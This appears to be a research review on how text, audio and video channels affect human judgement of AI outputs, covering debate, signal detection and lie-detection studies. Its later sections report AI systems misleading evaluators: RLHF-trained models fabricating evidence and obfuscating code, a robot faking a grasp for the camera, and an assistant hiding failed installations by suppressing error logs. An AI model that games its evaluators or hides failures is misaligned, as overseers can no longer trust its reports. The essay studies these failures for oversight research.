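# Text, audio or video: how the observation channel affects human judgement of AI outputs

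## Observation channels and how judgement through them is measured

An observation channel is the form in which an AI system's output reaches the person judging it. Suppose a tenant asks an AI system how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The system answers in four sentences, giving the number of days in the second and an exception in the fourth. The tenant could read the answer on a screen, hear a synthetic voice speak it, or watch a computer-generated face deliver it. The words and the law they describe are the same in all three cases.

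On the screen, the tenant can skim to the number, read the exception, and then go back to compare the two. Text also carries layout, such as tables and bold numbers, which has no spoken form. Speech adds pitch, pace, pauses and emphasis, but the tenant hears it in sequence and can't glance back at the number when the exception comes. A talking face adds gaze and expression to the voice, and gives the tenant one more thing to attend to.

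In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked one group of people to rate AI answers in text and another group to rate the same answers in audio. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once without skipping ahead. They could then replay it as often as they liked, to match the readers' freedom to reread. Audio trials took 136 seconds on average, and text trials took 79 seconds.

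One channel is richer than another if it carries everything the other does and more. A recording is richer than its transcript, and a video with sound is richer than the sound alone. The definition fits less neatly when an AI answer written for the screen is read aloud, because the spoken version loses the layout and makes rereading slow. A channel can also be made richer without sound or pictures, for example by showing an overseer the answer along with its sources, an argument against it, or a self-reported log of the system's steps.

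### Why developers depend on human judges

A judge is a person who decides whether a statement or an answer is true, honest or good. A mistaken judgement affects more people when it is used to build an AI system than when one person relies on it for their own decision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly on it. A rater is a judge whose ratings developers collect for this kind of training or for evaluation.

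Training of this kind reinforces whatever raters reward, including what they reward by mistake. For example, raters tend to prefer longer answers, so training on their choices favours padding. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of such errors. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, treats it as well documented that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead the evaluators.

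The trouble grows when the system's knowledge exceeds the rater's. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods aim to let people correctly judge AI outputs on tasks they could not judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed one such method, debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents argue for opposing answers in short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a person then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

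One argument for debate rests on an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for a computer. A judge with limited computing power who checks answers directly can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to verify. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, they can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is much larger. The analogy assumes that the judge never misreads a step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, therefore lists "good human input" among its assumptions, meaning that human judgements must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that people actually judge.

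### Sincerity, correctness and preference

Someone judging the rent answer may be asking whether the speaker is sincere, whether the answer is correct, or whether it is nicer than another answer. People easily confuse these questions and often cite experiments on one as evidence about another.

Lie-detection research studies sincerity rather than correctness. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability and the need to put the liar*, use a common definition of deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone else believe something the communicator considers untrue. A friend who remembers last year's tenancy law gives a sincere but wrong answer, and a landlord who bluffs may give the right number of days by accident.

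The gap is wider with AI systems. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) point out that a system can give plausible wrong answers without any intention to deceive, since a model trained on human judgements might have no standard of truth apart from which answers people call best. Preference is different again, because a rater can like an answer for its tone without checking whether its figures are correct.

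A result about one question cannot be applied to another without an argument. Suppose people catch liars more often when listening than when reading. To conclude that they would also catch wrong AI answers more often when listening, one would have to show that the system in some sense registers the answer as false, that this changes its voice, and that listeners can detect the change. An ordinary mistake does not meet the first condition. Preference raises a further difficulty because there is often no independent fact about which answer a person ought to prefer. Researchers can measure how far raters agree, but they cannot count errors without an outside standard.

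### Sensitivity and response bias

Judgements of sincerity and correctness can be marked right or wrong. The percentage that are right is the obvious measure but a poor one, because a judge can get the same high score by catching errors or by happening to favour the answer that is more often right.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates a judge's sensitivity from their response bias. Every answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is false. False answers give more on average, but the amount varies for both true and false answers. The simplest version of the theory represents this as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of answer. The judge sets a threshold, or criterion, and flags every answer above it as false. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the judge tells true from false, measured as the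 distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Response bias is the judge's general tendency to say "true" or "false" regardless of the answer. The position of the threshold reflects this bias.

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

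A hit here is a wrong answer that the judge flags, and a false alarm is a right answer that the judge flags. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52, 30% becomes −0.52 and 85% becomes 1.04. When c is zero, the judge leans neither way, and when c is negative, the judge leans towards flagging.

Suppose the same judge sees AI answers through two channels. Through channel A, the judge flags 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. Through channel B, the judge flags 85% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones. Channel B looks better if we count only the errors caught.

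| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (hits) | 70% | 85% |
| Right answers flagged (false alarms) | 30% | 50% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.52 |
| Percent correct if 10% of answers are wrong | 70% | 53.5% |
| Percent correct if 50% of answers are wrong | 70% | 67.5% |
| Percent correct if 80% of answers are wrong | 70% | 78% |

The sensitivities are practically equal, so channel B made the judge more cautious but no better at telling good answers from bad. The last three rows show how badly percent correct can mislead. By that measure, B looks far worse than A, slightly worse, or clearly better, depending only on how many wrong answers the experimenter included. Outside the laboratory, the mix of right and wrong answers is often lopsided. AISI expects that a person auditing an AI system's work for rare failures will see material that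 is nearly all fine.

More caution may still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. But people adjust their thresholds to the payoffs, so an organisation could try to get the same effect on channel A by telling its judges to be more suspicious. Better discrimination is harder to achieve, and it is the benefit an organisation would hope to get from paying for a richer channel.

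Truth bias is the tendency to judge more messages true than the evidence warrants. It makes people look better at recognising truths than at recognising lies, as *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* notes, and the effect is pure arithmetic. Someone who ignores the messages altogether and says "true" to 60% of them will be right about 60% of the truths and 40% of the lies. Wright and colleagues apply the same two formulas to lie detection, with lies in the place of wrong answers. (Their article gives the sign of c the wrong way round. Under the formula a negative value means a readiness to cry "lie", and their own participants, who called only 46.7% of statements true, averaged −0.086.)

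A person's threshold for reporting something can also hide what they have taken in. Nartker and colleagues had people compare the arms of a cross while an unexpected red line appeared to one side. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% correctly picked the side where the line had appeared, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A rater who reports no problem with an answer may likewise have registered something without reporting it.

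Researchers on AI oversight have only recently started using these tools. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying them to human overseers, who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises studies of AI-assisted decisions for usually reporting accuracy and reliance, meaning agreement with the AI's output, and so missing any shift in the threshold. Agreement is also the wrong target, because appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A tenant who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, without having caught a single error.

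*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a current example, although its overseers are five language models, not people. The models had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, and when a recommendation was wrong, they were always shown a review that exposed the error. The experimenters varied how much detail the recommender gave about its own checking. On average, the overseers caught 99.3% of the errors with no account of the checking and 100% with the most elaborate one. But in the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections of good recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed.

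Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift in the criterion with detection intact. The hit rate did hold steady, but sensitivity (d′) falls when false alarms rise and the hit rate is already too high to rise with them. At a fixed hit rate of 99%, a rise in false alarms from 58% to 96% would lower d′ from about 2.1 to about 0.6. Estimates this close to the ceiling are also fragile, because z has no finite value at 100% and researchers have to apply a correction. Errors that are harder to detect would give a cleaner test.

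### Tells, and how the question entered AI safety

A channel can raise sensitivity only if it carries useful information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, which must be available to the overseer in time and which the overseer must then notice. Cue validity is how strongly a feature of a message is actually linked to the message being false or deceptive. A tell is an involuntary sign of lying, such as a delay or a change of voice, that a human liar may show but an AI system might not.

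Wright and colleagues measured how long speakers took to begin a truth or a lie, a delay that an ordinary transcript would leave out. In small groups, 51 adults argued for opinions they held or did not hold, while the others in the group judged whether each speaker was being truthful. Speakers took 4.6 seconds on average to begin a truth and 6.5 seconds to begin a lie. Individual times varied by two or three seconds around those averages, so many truths started later than many lies. Listeners, who could hear the delay, were right 54.1% of the time, which is about the usual figure in lie-detection experiments.

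When the subject came up in AI safety, the aim was to remove such signs. The first debate experiment had used a simple image classifier as its judge, so it did not show how well people would judge. Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, proposed testing this with people as the debaters too, because the AI systems of 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language. An honest person would argue against a lying one, and a third person would decide between them.

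That design has a flaw if the judge can see or hear the debaters. Irving and Askell therefore included "No 'tells'" in their requirements for a good experiment, naming tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to construct a plausible lie. If an honest debater wins because the opponent gives such a sign, the win isn't evidence about debates between machines. They proposed showing judges the completed transcript instead of the live exchange, but warned that some tells might remain.

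They had seen this problem in their own game, in which two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One argues for the true animal and the other for the false one, and both may draw rectangles on the image to show where an ear or a paw supposedly is. The judge sees only the rectangles until the end, when each debater may reveal a single pixel, the only contribution that cannot be a lie. A good honest player narrows the disagreement to smaller and smaller patches until one pixel settles it. In informal play, the honest side usually won.

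But a judge could ruin the game by asking each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player can report what they see, while a human liar has to invent a consistent picture quickly. Irving and Askell thought this worse than ordinary noise because it biases the game towards honesty. An experimenter who missed the bias would conclude that debate works, when the result depended on a limit on human improvisation that a fluent AI system may not share.

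Transcripts had a drawback too. In an informal debate on a question from theoretical computer science, Irving and Askell limited the judge's participation to keep the transcript clean. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never found out what had gone wrong. In the next debate they let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the transcript to several other people in case the first judge had relied on the debaters' facial expressions. All of them identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell called this check far from perfect, and one debate is only anecdotal evidence, but it illustrates how a live exchange can help the judge clear up a misunderstanding while also exposing the judge to the debaters' tells. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that an OpenAI team went on to investigate human debates in the second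 half of 2019.

Irving and Askell wanted to keep tells out of the experiment because an AI system might not have them. In its later agenda, AISI observes that people can judge how trustworthy an expert's message is from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, even when they know little of the subject. It asks whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains, and whether interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might help find them. AISI also asks whether raters judge better when they can question the model, when they have more time to reflect, or when a second copy of the model points out flaws in the first copy's argument.

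The vocal signs of lying in people give little reason to expect similar signs in AI speech. A person who lies aloud has to both invent the story and speak it, and the strain of inventing it may affect their voice. In a common arrangement for AI speech, a language model writes the text and a separate text-to-speech program reads it aloud. The program receives only the text, with no information about how the model produced it. Broukhim and colleagues chose their main voice because it was neutral and clear. In a follow-up, they kept the words the same and used three other voices, some of which varied much more in pitch than others. These changes of voice had no bearing on whether the answers were true.

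A synthetic voice is itself an output, and developers can select or train it as they do the words. If raters give higher marks to speech that sounds confident, training on those marks will produce confident-sounding speech for both right and wrong answers. Some newer systems generate speech directly, using one network for both words and sound, so the voice could conceivably be connected to the model's internal state. Researchers would have to measure the validity of such vocal cues from scratch, because a pause associated with lying in people might have a different association, or none, in a machine.

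## Theory: when extra information helps a judge and when it hurts

An ideal judge would assess a witness at least as well from a recording as from a transcript, because the recording contains every word of the transcript and the judge can ignore the voice if it is useless. The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s. Real judges differ from the ideal one in ways that can make extra information harmful, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the harm.

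### Blackwell's ordering

Let θ stand for the fact in question, for example whether a statement is true. A channel σ gives the judge an observation x with probability σ(x | θ). A second channel σ′ is a garbling of the first, or a degraded copy, if someone could produce its observations y from x without knowing θ:

σ′(y | θ) = Σₓ K(y | x) σ(x | θ)

Here K is a table of probabilities for turning each x into a y, and it must be the same whatever the truth is. Deleting part of x and adding random noise to x are both kinds of garbling.

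*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the result as three equivalent conditions. The first is that σ′ is a garbling of σ. The second is that every decision strategy available through σ′ is also available through σ. The third is that every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with σ, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they stand to lose by a mistake. (A Bayesian decision-maker updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then takes the option with the lowest expected loss.)

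As *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, a judge with the fuller channel can always pass its output through K and then decide exactly as they would have with the poorer one, so a garbling can't be better. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse, which is harder, by showing that if no such K exists, σ′ is strictly better for some decision.

A transcript is a garbling of an audio recording, even if it contains typing errors, because a typist can make it from the recording without knowing whether the speaker told the truth. Audio is likewise a garbling of video with sound, because it can be made by removing the picture. For an ideal judge, video with sound is therefore at least as good as audio, and audio is at least as good as a transcript.

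Silent video and audio have no such ranking. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) gives a test. Neither of two channels can be a garbling of the other if each is better for some decision. Audio is better for writing down the number of days a speaker mentions, while silent video is better for telling whether the speaker was reading from a sheet of paper.

When a text-to-speech program works from the text alone, its speech is a garbling of the text, because the program would read the same words in the same way whether they were true or false. The theorem therefore implies that an ideal judge who has the text gains nothing from also hearing it. The same is true of a computer-generated face that another program animates from the text alone. With human speakers, the transcript is instead a garbling of the speech, because it is made from the speech. The argument doesn't cover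 systems that generate speech directly.

### Where people depart from the ideal judge

The theorem requires a judge who knows how valid each cue is, weights the cues accordingly, and has enough attention to take them all in. People fall short of all three requirements, though not always by much.

In simple perceptual tasks, people can come close to combining information from different senses ideally. When they locate an object that they both see and hear, the ideal is to weight each sense by its reliability, the inverse of its variance. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* notes that in well-controlled experiments, the benefit of having both senses often matches the benefit this weighting would give.

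The benefit shrinks when the two cues seem to concern different things. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* compares the results of 23 papers on an index where 0 means no benefit from the second cue and 1 means the optimal benefit. The average was 0.89 when people perceived both cues as aspects of the same thing, and 0.37 when they did not. A speaker's tone and the correctness of a legal deadline seem closer to two different things than to aspects of the same thing. The comparison leaves out cues that are useless or contradict each other, which are the most likely to make judgements worse.

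Judges can weight information by its prominence instead of its usefulness. In *Factors Limiting Performance in a Multitone Intensity-Discrimination Task*, listeners judged the overall intensity of sequences that mixed loud and soft tones. They gave the soft tones too little weight, which reduced their sensitivity, although there was no sign that their hearing of the tones had become noisier.

People may also fail to notice that a cue is no longer reliable. Pairs who make decisions together tend to go with whoever is more confident, which usually helps. But *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes studies by Koriat in which pairs still followed the more confident person when confidence was misleading, and did worse together than alone.

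Economic theory gives a more general reason to expect that extra information can hurt a judge. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) considers agents who distort the beliefs a Bayesian would reach, in a way that does not depend on the channel. He calls an updating rule strictly Blackwell monotone if more information never makes the agent's decisions worse and always makes at least one possible decision better. Bayes' law is the only rule in this broad class that is strictly Blackwell monotone. The result does not show how large the loss would be or how often people would experience it.

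### A model with two cues

Suppose a judge has to decide whether an answer is true, and half of the answers are false. The judge gets a content cue from what the answer claims and a presentation cue from how it looks or sounds. The two cues vary independently from answer to answer, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their sensitivities are d₁ and d₂.

Let d₁ = 1. A judge who uses only the content and favours neither answer is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Here d′ = d₁, so the probability is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%.

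Now let the judge add the two cues with weights w₁ and w₂. The averages for true and false answers then lie w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ apart, and the standard deviation of the sum is √(w₁² + w₂²). Dividing one by the other gives the sensitivity:

d′ = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

With equal weights this becomes (d₁ + d₂)/√2. If the presentation cue is uninformative, d₂ is 0, so the cue adds noise but no signal and d′ falls from 1 to 0.71. The judge's accuracy drops by more than five percentage points, to 63.8%.

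For a judge who weights cues equally, the cue neither helps nor hurts when (1 + d₂)/√2 = 1, or d₂ = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. Below that value, the judge would do better without the cue, even though it carries information. Most of the signs of lying that researchers have measured in people are weaker than this.

The best weights are proportional to the sensitivities and give d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²), which is never lower than d₁. The table shows the judge's accuracy with these weights, with equal weights, and with a compromise in which presentation gets a quarter as much weight as content.

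| Sensitivity of the presentation cue, d₂ | Equal weights | Quarter weight on presentation | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 59.8% | 67.3% | 69.9% |
| 0 | 63.8% | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.3 | 67.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.41 | 69.1% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% |

A negative value means the cue points the wrong way, for example because false answers sound more assured than true ones. An ideal judge would know this, count assurance against an answer, and gain as much as from a cue of 0.3. A judge who takes assurance as a good sign drops to 59.8%.

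At d₂ = 0.3, even a perfect judge gains less than one percentage point from the cue, while weighting it equally subtracts about one and a half. The loss is small for a judge who gives presentation only a little weight. At a quarter weight, the break-even value of d₂ falls to about 0.12. Whether a richer channel hurts therefore depends on both how informative the added cues are and how much weight people give them.

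The model assumes that the errors in the two cues are unrelated. If they have a correlation of 0.5, a judge who gives equal weight to a worthless cue falls further, to 61.4%, but the ideal judge rises to 71.8%, because a cue that is useless alone can help correct another. For example, if fluent answers seem more convincing to a judge whatever they claim, an ideal judge who knew how fluent an answer was could subtract that effect.

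A presentation that never varies, such as the same warm voice for every answer, can't change how a judge ranks the answers, but it can make all of them seem truer. If the voice shifts the evidence by half a standard deviation, a judge who used to catch 69.1% of false answers and wrongly flag 30.9% of true ones will now catch 50% and wrongly flag 15.9%. The judge's response bias has changed, but d′ is still 1.

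Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, reach the same break-even value for two people who pool their judgements. Their model assumes that people share only how confident they are, and not separately how reliable they are. The pair's sensitivity is then (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the partners' individual sensitivities (notation from *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*). This is the equal-weights formula with people in place of cues. If one partner is less than about 40% as sensitive as the other, the better partner should do better alone.

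To test this, the experimenters showed pairs of men two brief displays and asked which one contained a patch of higher contrast. They secretly added visual noise to one partner's screen throughout. The 15 pairs who talked over their disagreements did worse than their better member, while another 15 pairs who could only show each other a confidence rating did not.

In a second experiment, both partners had equally clear screens. Talking now gave a reliable benefit, but pairs who talked and also had to show confidence ratings benefited less than pairs who only talked. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that rating one's own confidence took up attention. The parallel with a judge watching a video is loose, because the judge does not have to produce ratings, but the pairs with more information still benefited less.

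### The dilution effect

The two-cue model assumes that a judge attends to a worthless cue. Psychologists have looked for something like this in experiments on the dilution effect. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to predict how a person would behave. Some were told a relevant fact, such as a category the person belonged to. Others were told the same fact along with irrelevant details. The added details made predictions less extreme, as though they had diluted the relevant fact.

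Predictions can become less extreme and still tell cases apart equally well. Suppose a judge thinks bad answers are 80% likely to be false and good ones 20% likely, and irrelevant details move these estimates to 65% and 35%. If the judge flags anything above 50%, every verdict stays the same. Verdicts get worse only if the details vary from answer to answer and push some estimates across 50%. The dilution effect is therefore evidence that irrelevant information influences people's predictions, but it does not establish the loss of sensitivity in the two-cue model.

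Later experimenters disputed the cause of the dilution effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the extra details made the person seem less typical of the category. They could produce, remove or reverse the effect by choosing details that were more or less typical. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* used simple perceptual stimuli and asked people how much more likely each piece of evidence made one hypothesis than another. People combined two pieces of evidence accurately but overestimated the useful piece when they saw it alone. On this account, the extra information corrects that overestimate.

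*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to people's usual assumption in conversation that what they are told is relevant. Reading something good or bad about a product affected participants' opinion of it, but less so when useless information was added. If this explanation is right, giving overseers a video along with the transcript also gives them a reason to think the video matters. Employers routinely add an interview to the written record when hiring, and interviews have sometimes made predictions less accurate.

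### When the sender learns from the verdicts

The arguments so far, including Blackwell's theorem, assume that messages depend on the truth in the same way in both channels being compared. This assumption can fail when the sender adapts to the judge. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites a known result from game theory that new common knowledge can leave every player worse off when their interests compete.

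RLHF makes the sender adapt, so a measurement of cue validity from before training can be out of date. Suppose that before training, true answers tend to be better presented than false ones, with d₂ = 0.6. A judge who weights content and presentation equally is then right 71.4% of the time and has good reason to trust the presentation. Training may make false answers sound more assured, because that can be easier than making them correct. Once false answers sound as good as true ones, d₂ is 0 and the same judge is right 63.8% of the time. If the sender puts more rhetorical effort into answers with weak content, d₂ becomes negative.

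Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two options and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could write tests and run the code.

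Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The experimenters trained one version of the question-answering model on ratings from a similar task and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

| | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from a similar task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
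| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss, but it doesn't show that the judges' sensitivity had turned negative. Judges who approve most answers can also have an error rate this high when many of the answers are wrong. The published rates do not separate a loss of sensitivity from a greater readiness to approve.

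After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the program from after training passed 26.8% of the official tests and all of the evaluators' tests. Students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lower effort doesn't explain the result.

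The programming result depends partly on how Wen and colleagues set up the reward. They had seen evaluators check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the official set. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63), but it was a deliberately weak check. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their incorrect programs misled people far less often.

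These percentages come from small models, far weaker than the systems of 2026, and from judges who were short of time, so they may not apply to other settings. Emmons and colleagues cite other evidence for the mechanism, an experiment by Williams and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback also taught language models to mislead people.

All of this happened without sound or pictures. Text has its own presentation cues, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long. A voice would give training more features to adjust. Letting the students run the programs gave them a different kind of information, because a program that fails a test is wrong however well it reads. But running the programs protected the students only from errors that their own tests exposed.

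### When the channel shows too little

A narrower channel gives a system fewer features to polish, but it also lets a judge miss more failures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot trained this way that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

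A grasp and a hand in front of the object differed in depth, which a flat image does not show. The developers added thick white lines to the scene to make distances easier to judge, which gave the evaluators the one piece of information they were missing.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, an AI system acts, and a person who sees only part of what happened compares the results. G is the true value of a sequence of events, and G_obs is the value the person would expect from what they saw. Each sequence has an overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and an underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

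Let J and J_obs be the averages of G and G_obs under a given policy, meaning a rule for how the system acts. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so it picks the policy with the highest J_obs, the one that looks best. Two kinds of failure can follow:

- Deceptive inflation: compared with the truly best policy, the system's policy looks better and people overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: compared with the truly best policy, the system's policy is worse but people underestimate it less. The system has given up real value to make a good impression.

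Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same observation. They prove that if RLHF picks a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy would not look best, at least one of these failures must occur. By definition, J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻. The chosen policy has a higher J_obs than the truly optimal one but a lower J, so its average overestimation (E⁺) must be higher or its average underestimation (E⁻) must be lower.

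Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a short command that suppresses error messages. If an installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the log is blank on that point, just as it would be if the assistant had never tried, so the evaluator has to guess which happened. A blank log looks better than a reported failure as long as the evaluator thinks the assistant may never have tried. Hiding errors carries its own penalty in the example, so it benefits the assistant only when the evaluator's suspicion is below a certain level. In that case, training produces an assistant that hides its failures.

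Suspicion doesn't always solve the problem. In a companion example, the default log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. An evaluator who takes this to mean that nothing was done will lead the assistant to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not see. This is overjustification, and it means a system can learn to show too much as well as too little.

One could try to correct for the missing information by modelling what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. In four small simulations, this produced the right policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. But Lang and colleagues show that the correction is limited even with endless feedback and a perfect model of the evaluator. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore can't show how much they would mind the messages being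 switched off, and a system could learn to value switching them off. Only a fuller view or some way to question the system would provide the missing information.

### When a helpful system shows less

An assistant might also restrict what a person sees for the person's own good. Emmons and colleagues study assistants that share the person's goals completely. They say an assistant interferes if it gives the person an observation that is less informative, under Blackwell's ordering, than another it could have given with otherwise the same effects.

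In one example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal chance. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. The person follows a standard model of imperfect rationality, in which the chance of picking the better option is 1/(1 + e^−Δ) when the options appear to differ in value by Δ.

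With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so the person picks it 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person picks correctly 99.9% of the time when the gap is 7 but only 73.1% of the time when the gap is 1, which gives an average of 3.86. More information made the person worse off, but only slightly, because the extra mistakes came when the gap was 1.

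This assumes that people choose more carelessly when less is at stake. It leaves out the effort of reading a long manual, which may be the more common reason for preferring a summary.

In another of their examples, an assistant knows which versions of a program will work on a person's computer. The person sees only a list of available versions, and the assistant can't send a message. The best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides an available version, but anyone who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shorter list than from the full one.

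The need for such filtering disappears if the assistant can send messages freely, but Emmons and colleagues expect it to persist in practice because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. Their argument is of limited use to an overseer because it applies to an assistant that shares the person's goals, and the overseer is often trying to find out whether a system does.

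## Meta-analyses of lie detection by medium

Since at least 1941, psychologists have tested how well people can tell when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) statistically pooled the results of many of these studies in a meta-analysis. It covered 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished, in which 24,483 people, in 384 separate samples, judged statements by 4,435 others.

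In a typical study, 41 judges assessed one statement from each of 16 strangers. Half of the statements were lies, most were under about a minute long, and the judges had to decide immediately. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges received training, knew the speakers already, or had aids such as polygraph records.

### Accuracy and truth bias

On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The middle half of the samples scored between 50% and 58%. The highest score was 73% and the lowest was 31%, but scores that far from the average came from small studies. In the study with the most judgements (10,304), accuracy was 54.3%.

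For 207 samples, Bond and DePaulo could separate the results for truths and lies. Judges correctly classified 61.3% of the truths and 47.6% of the lies. With lies in the place of wrong answers, the hit rate is 47.6% and the false-alarm rate is 38.7%, which gives:

d′ = z(0.476) − z(0.387) ≈ 0.23

c = −½ × [z(0.476) + z(0.387)] ≈ 0.17

Bond and DePaulo also calculated d′ for each sample separately; the average was 0.24. At this value, the bell curves for lies and truths share about 90% of their area, so most lies look just like truths to the judge. The positive c reflects truth bias. In samples where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to doubt more of the truths, which suggests that judges' suspicion varied more between studies than their ability to tell lies from truths.

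Truth bias may be even stronger in daily life than in the laboratory. Bond and DePaulo point out that people accept much of what they hear in daily life without thinking, whereas participants in experiments must judge every statement.

### Comparisons of media

About 260 of the 384 samples judged video with sound, 47 judged silent video and 42 judged audio. Some 20 more used another medium, and the rest had the same judges use several. (The printed counts and percentages disagree by a few samples.) The averages for the three main media were:

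| | Silent video | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 50.5% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Statements judged true | 52.2% | 58.8% | 56.3% |

These averages come from different studies, so the speakers and the lies may differ along with the medium. Bond and DePaulo therefore also looked at 177 comparisons between media from 50 studies in which the experimenters varied the medium.

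| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video against video with sound | 58 | −0.44 |
| Silent video against audio | 34 | −0.37 |
| Silent video against transcript | 10 | −0.28 |
| Audio against video with sound | 47 | −0.06 (not significant) |

The differences are measured in standard deviations, mostly of the variation between judges, and are not differences in d′. Because judges in these experiments vary little, people's small advantage over guessing comes to about 0.40 on this scale, and a difference of 0.44 between two media amounts to only a few percentage points.

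Silent video, the only one of the four media without the speaker's words, is clearly the worst for detecting lies. Transcripts, audio and video with sound did not differ significantly. The evidence that the picture adds little to the sound is fairly strong, since the confidence interval for that comparison runs from almost no difference to an advantage of 0.11 (roughly one percentage point) for video with sound.

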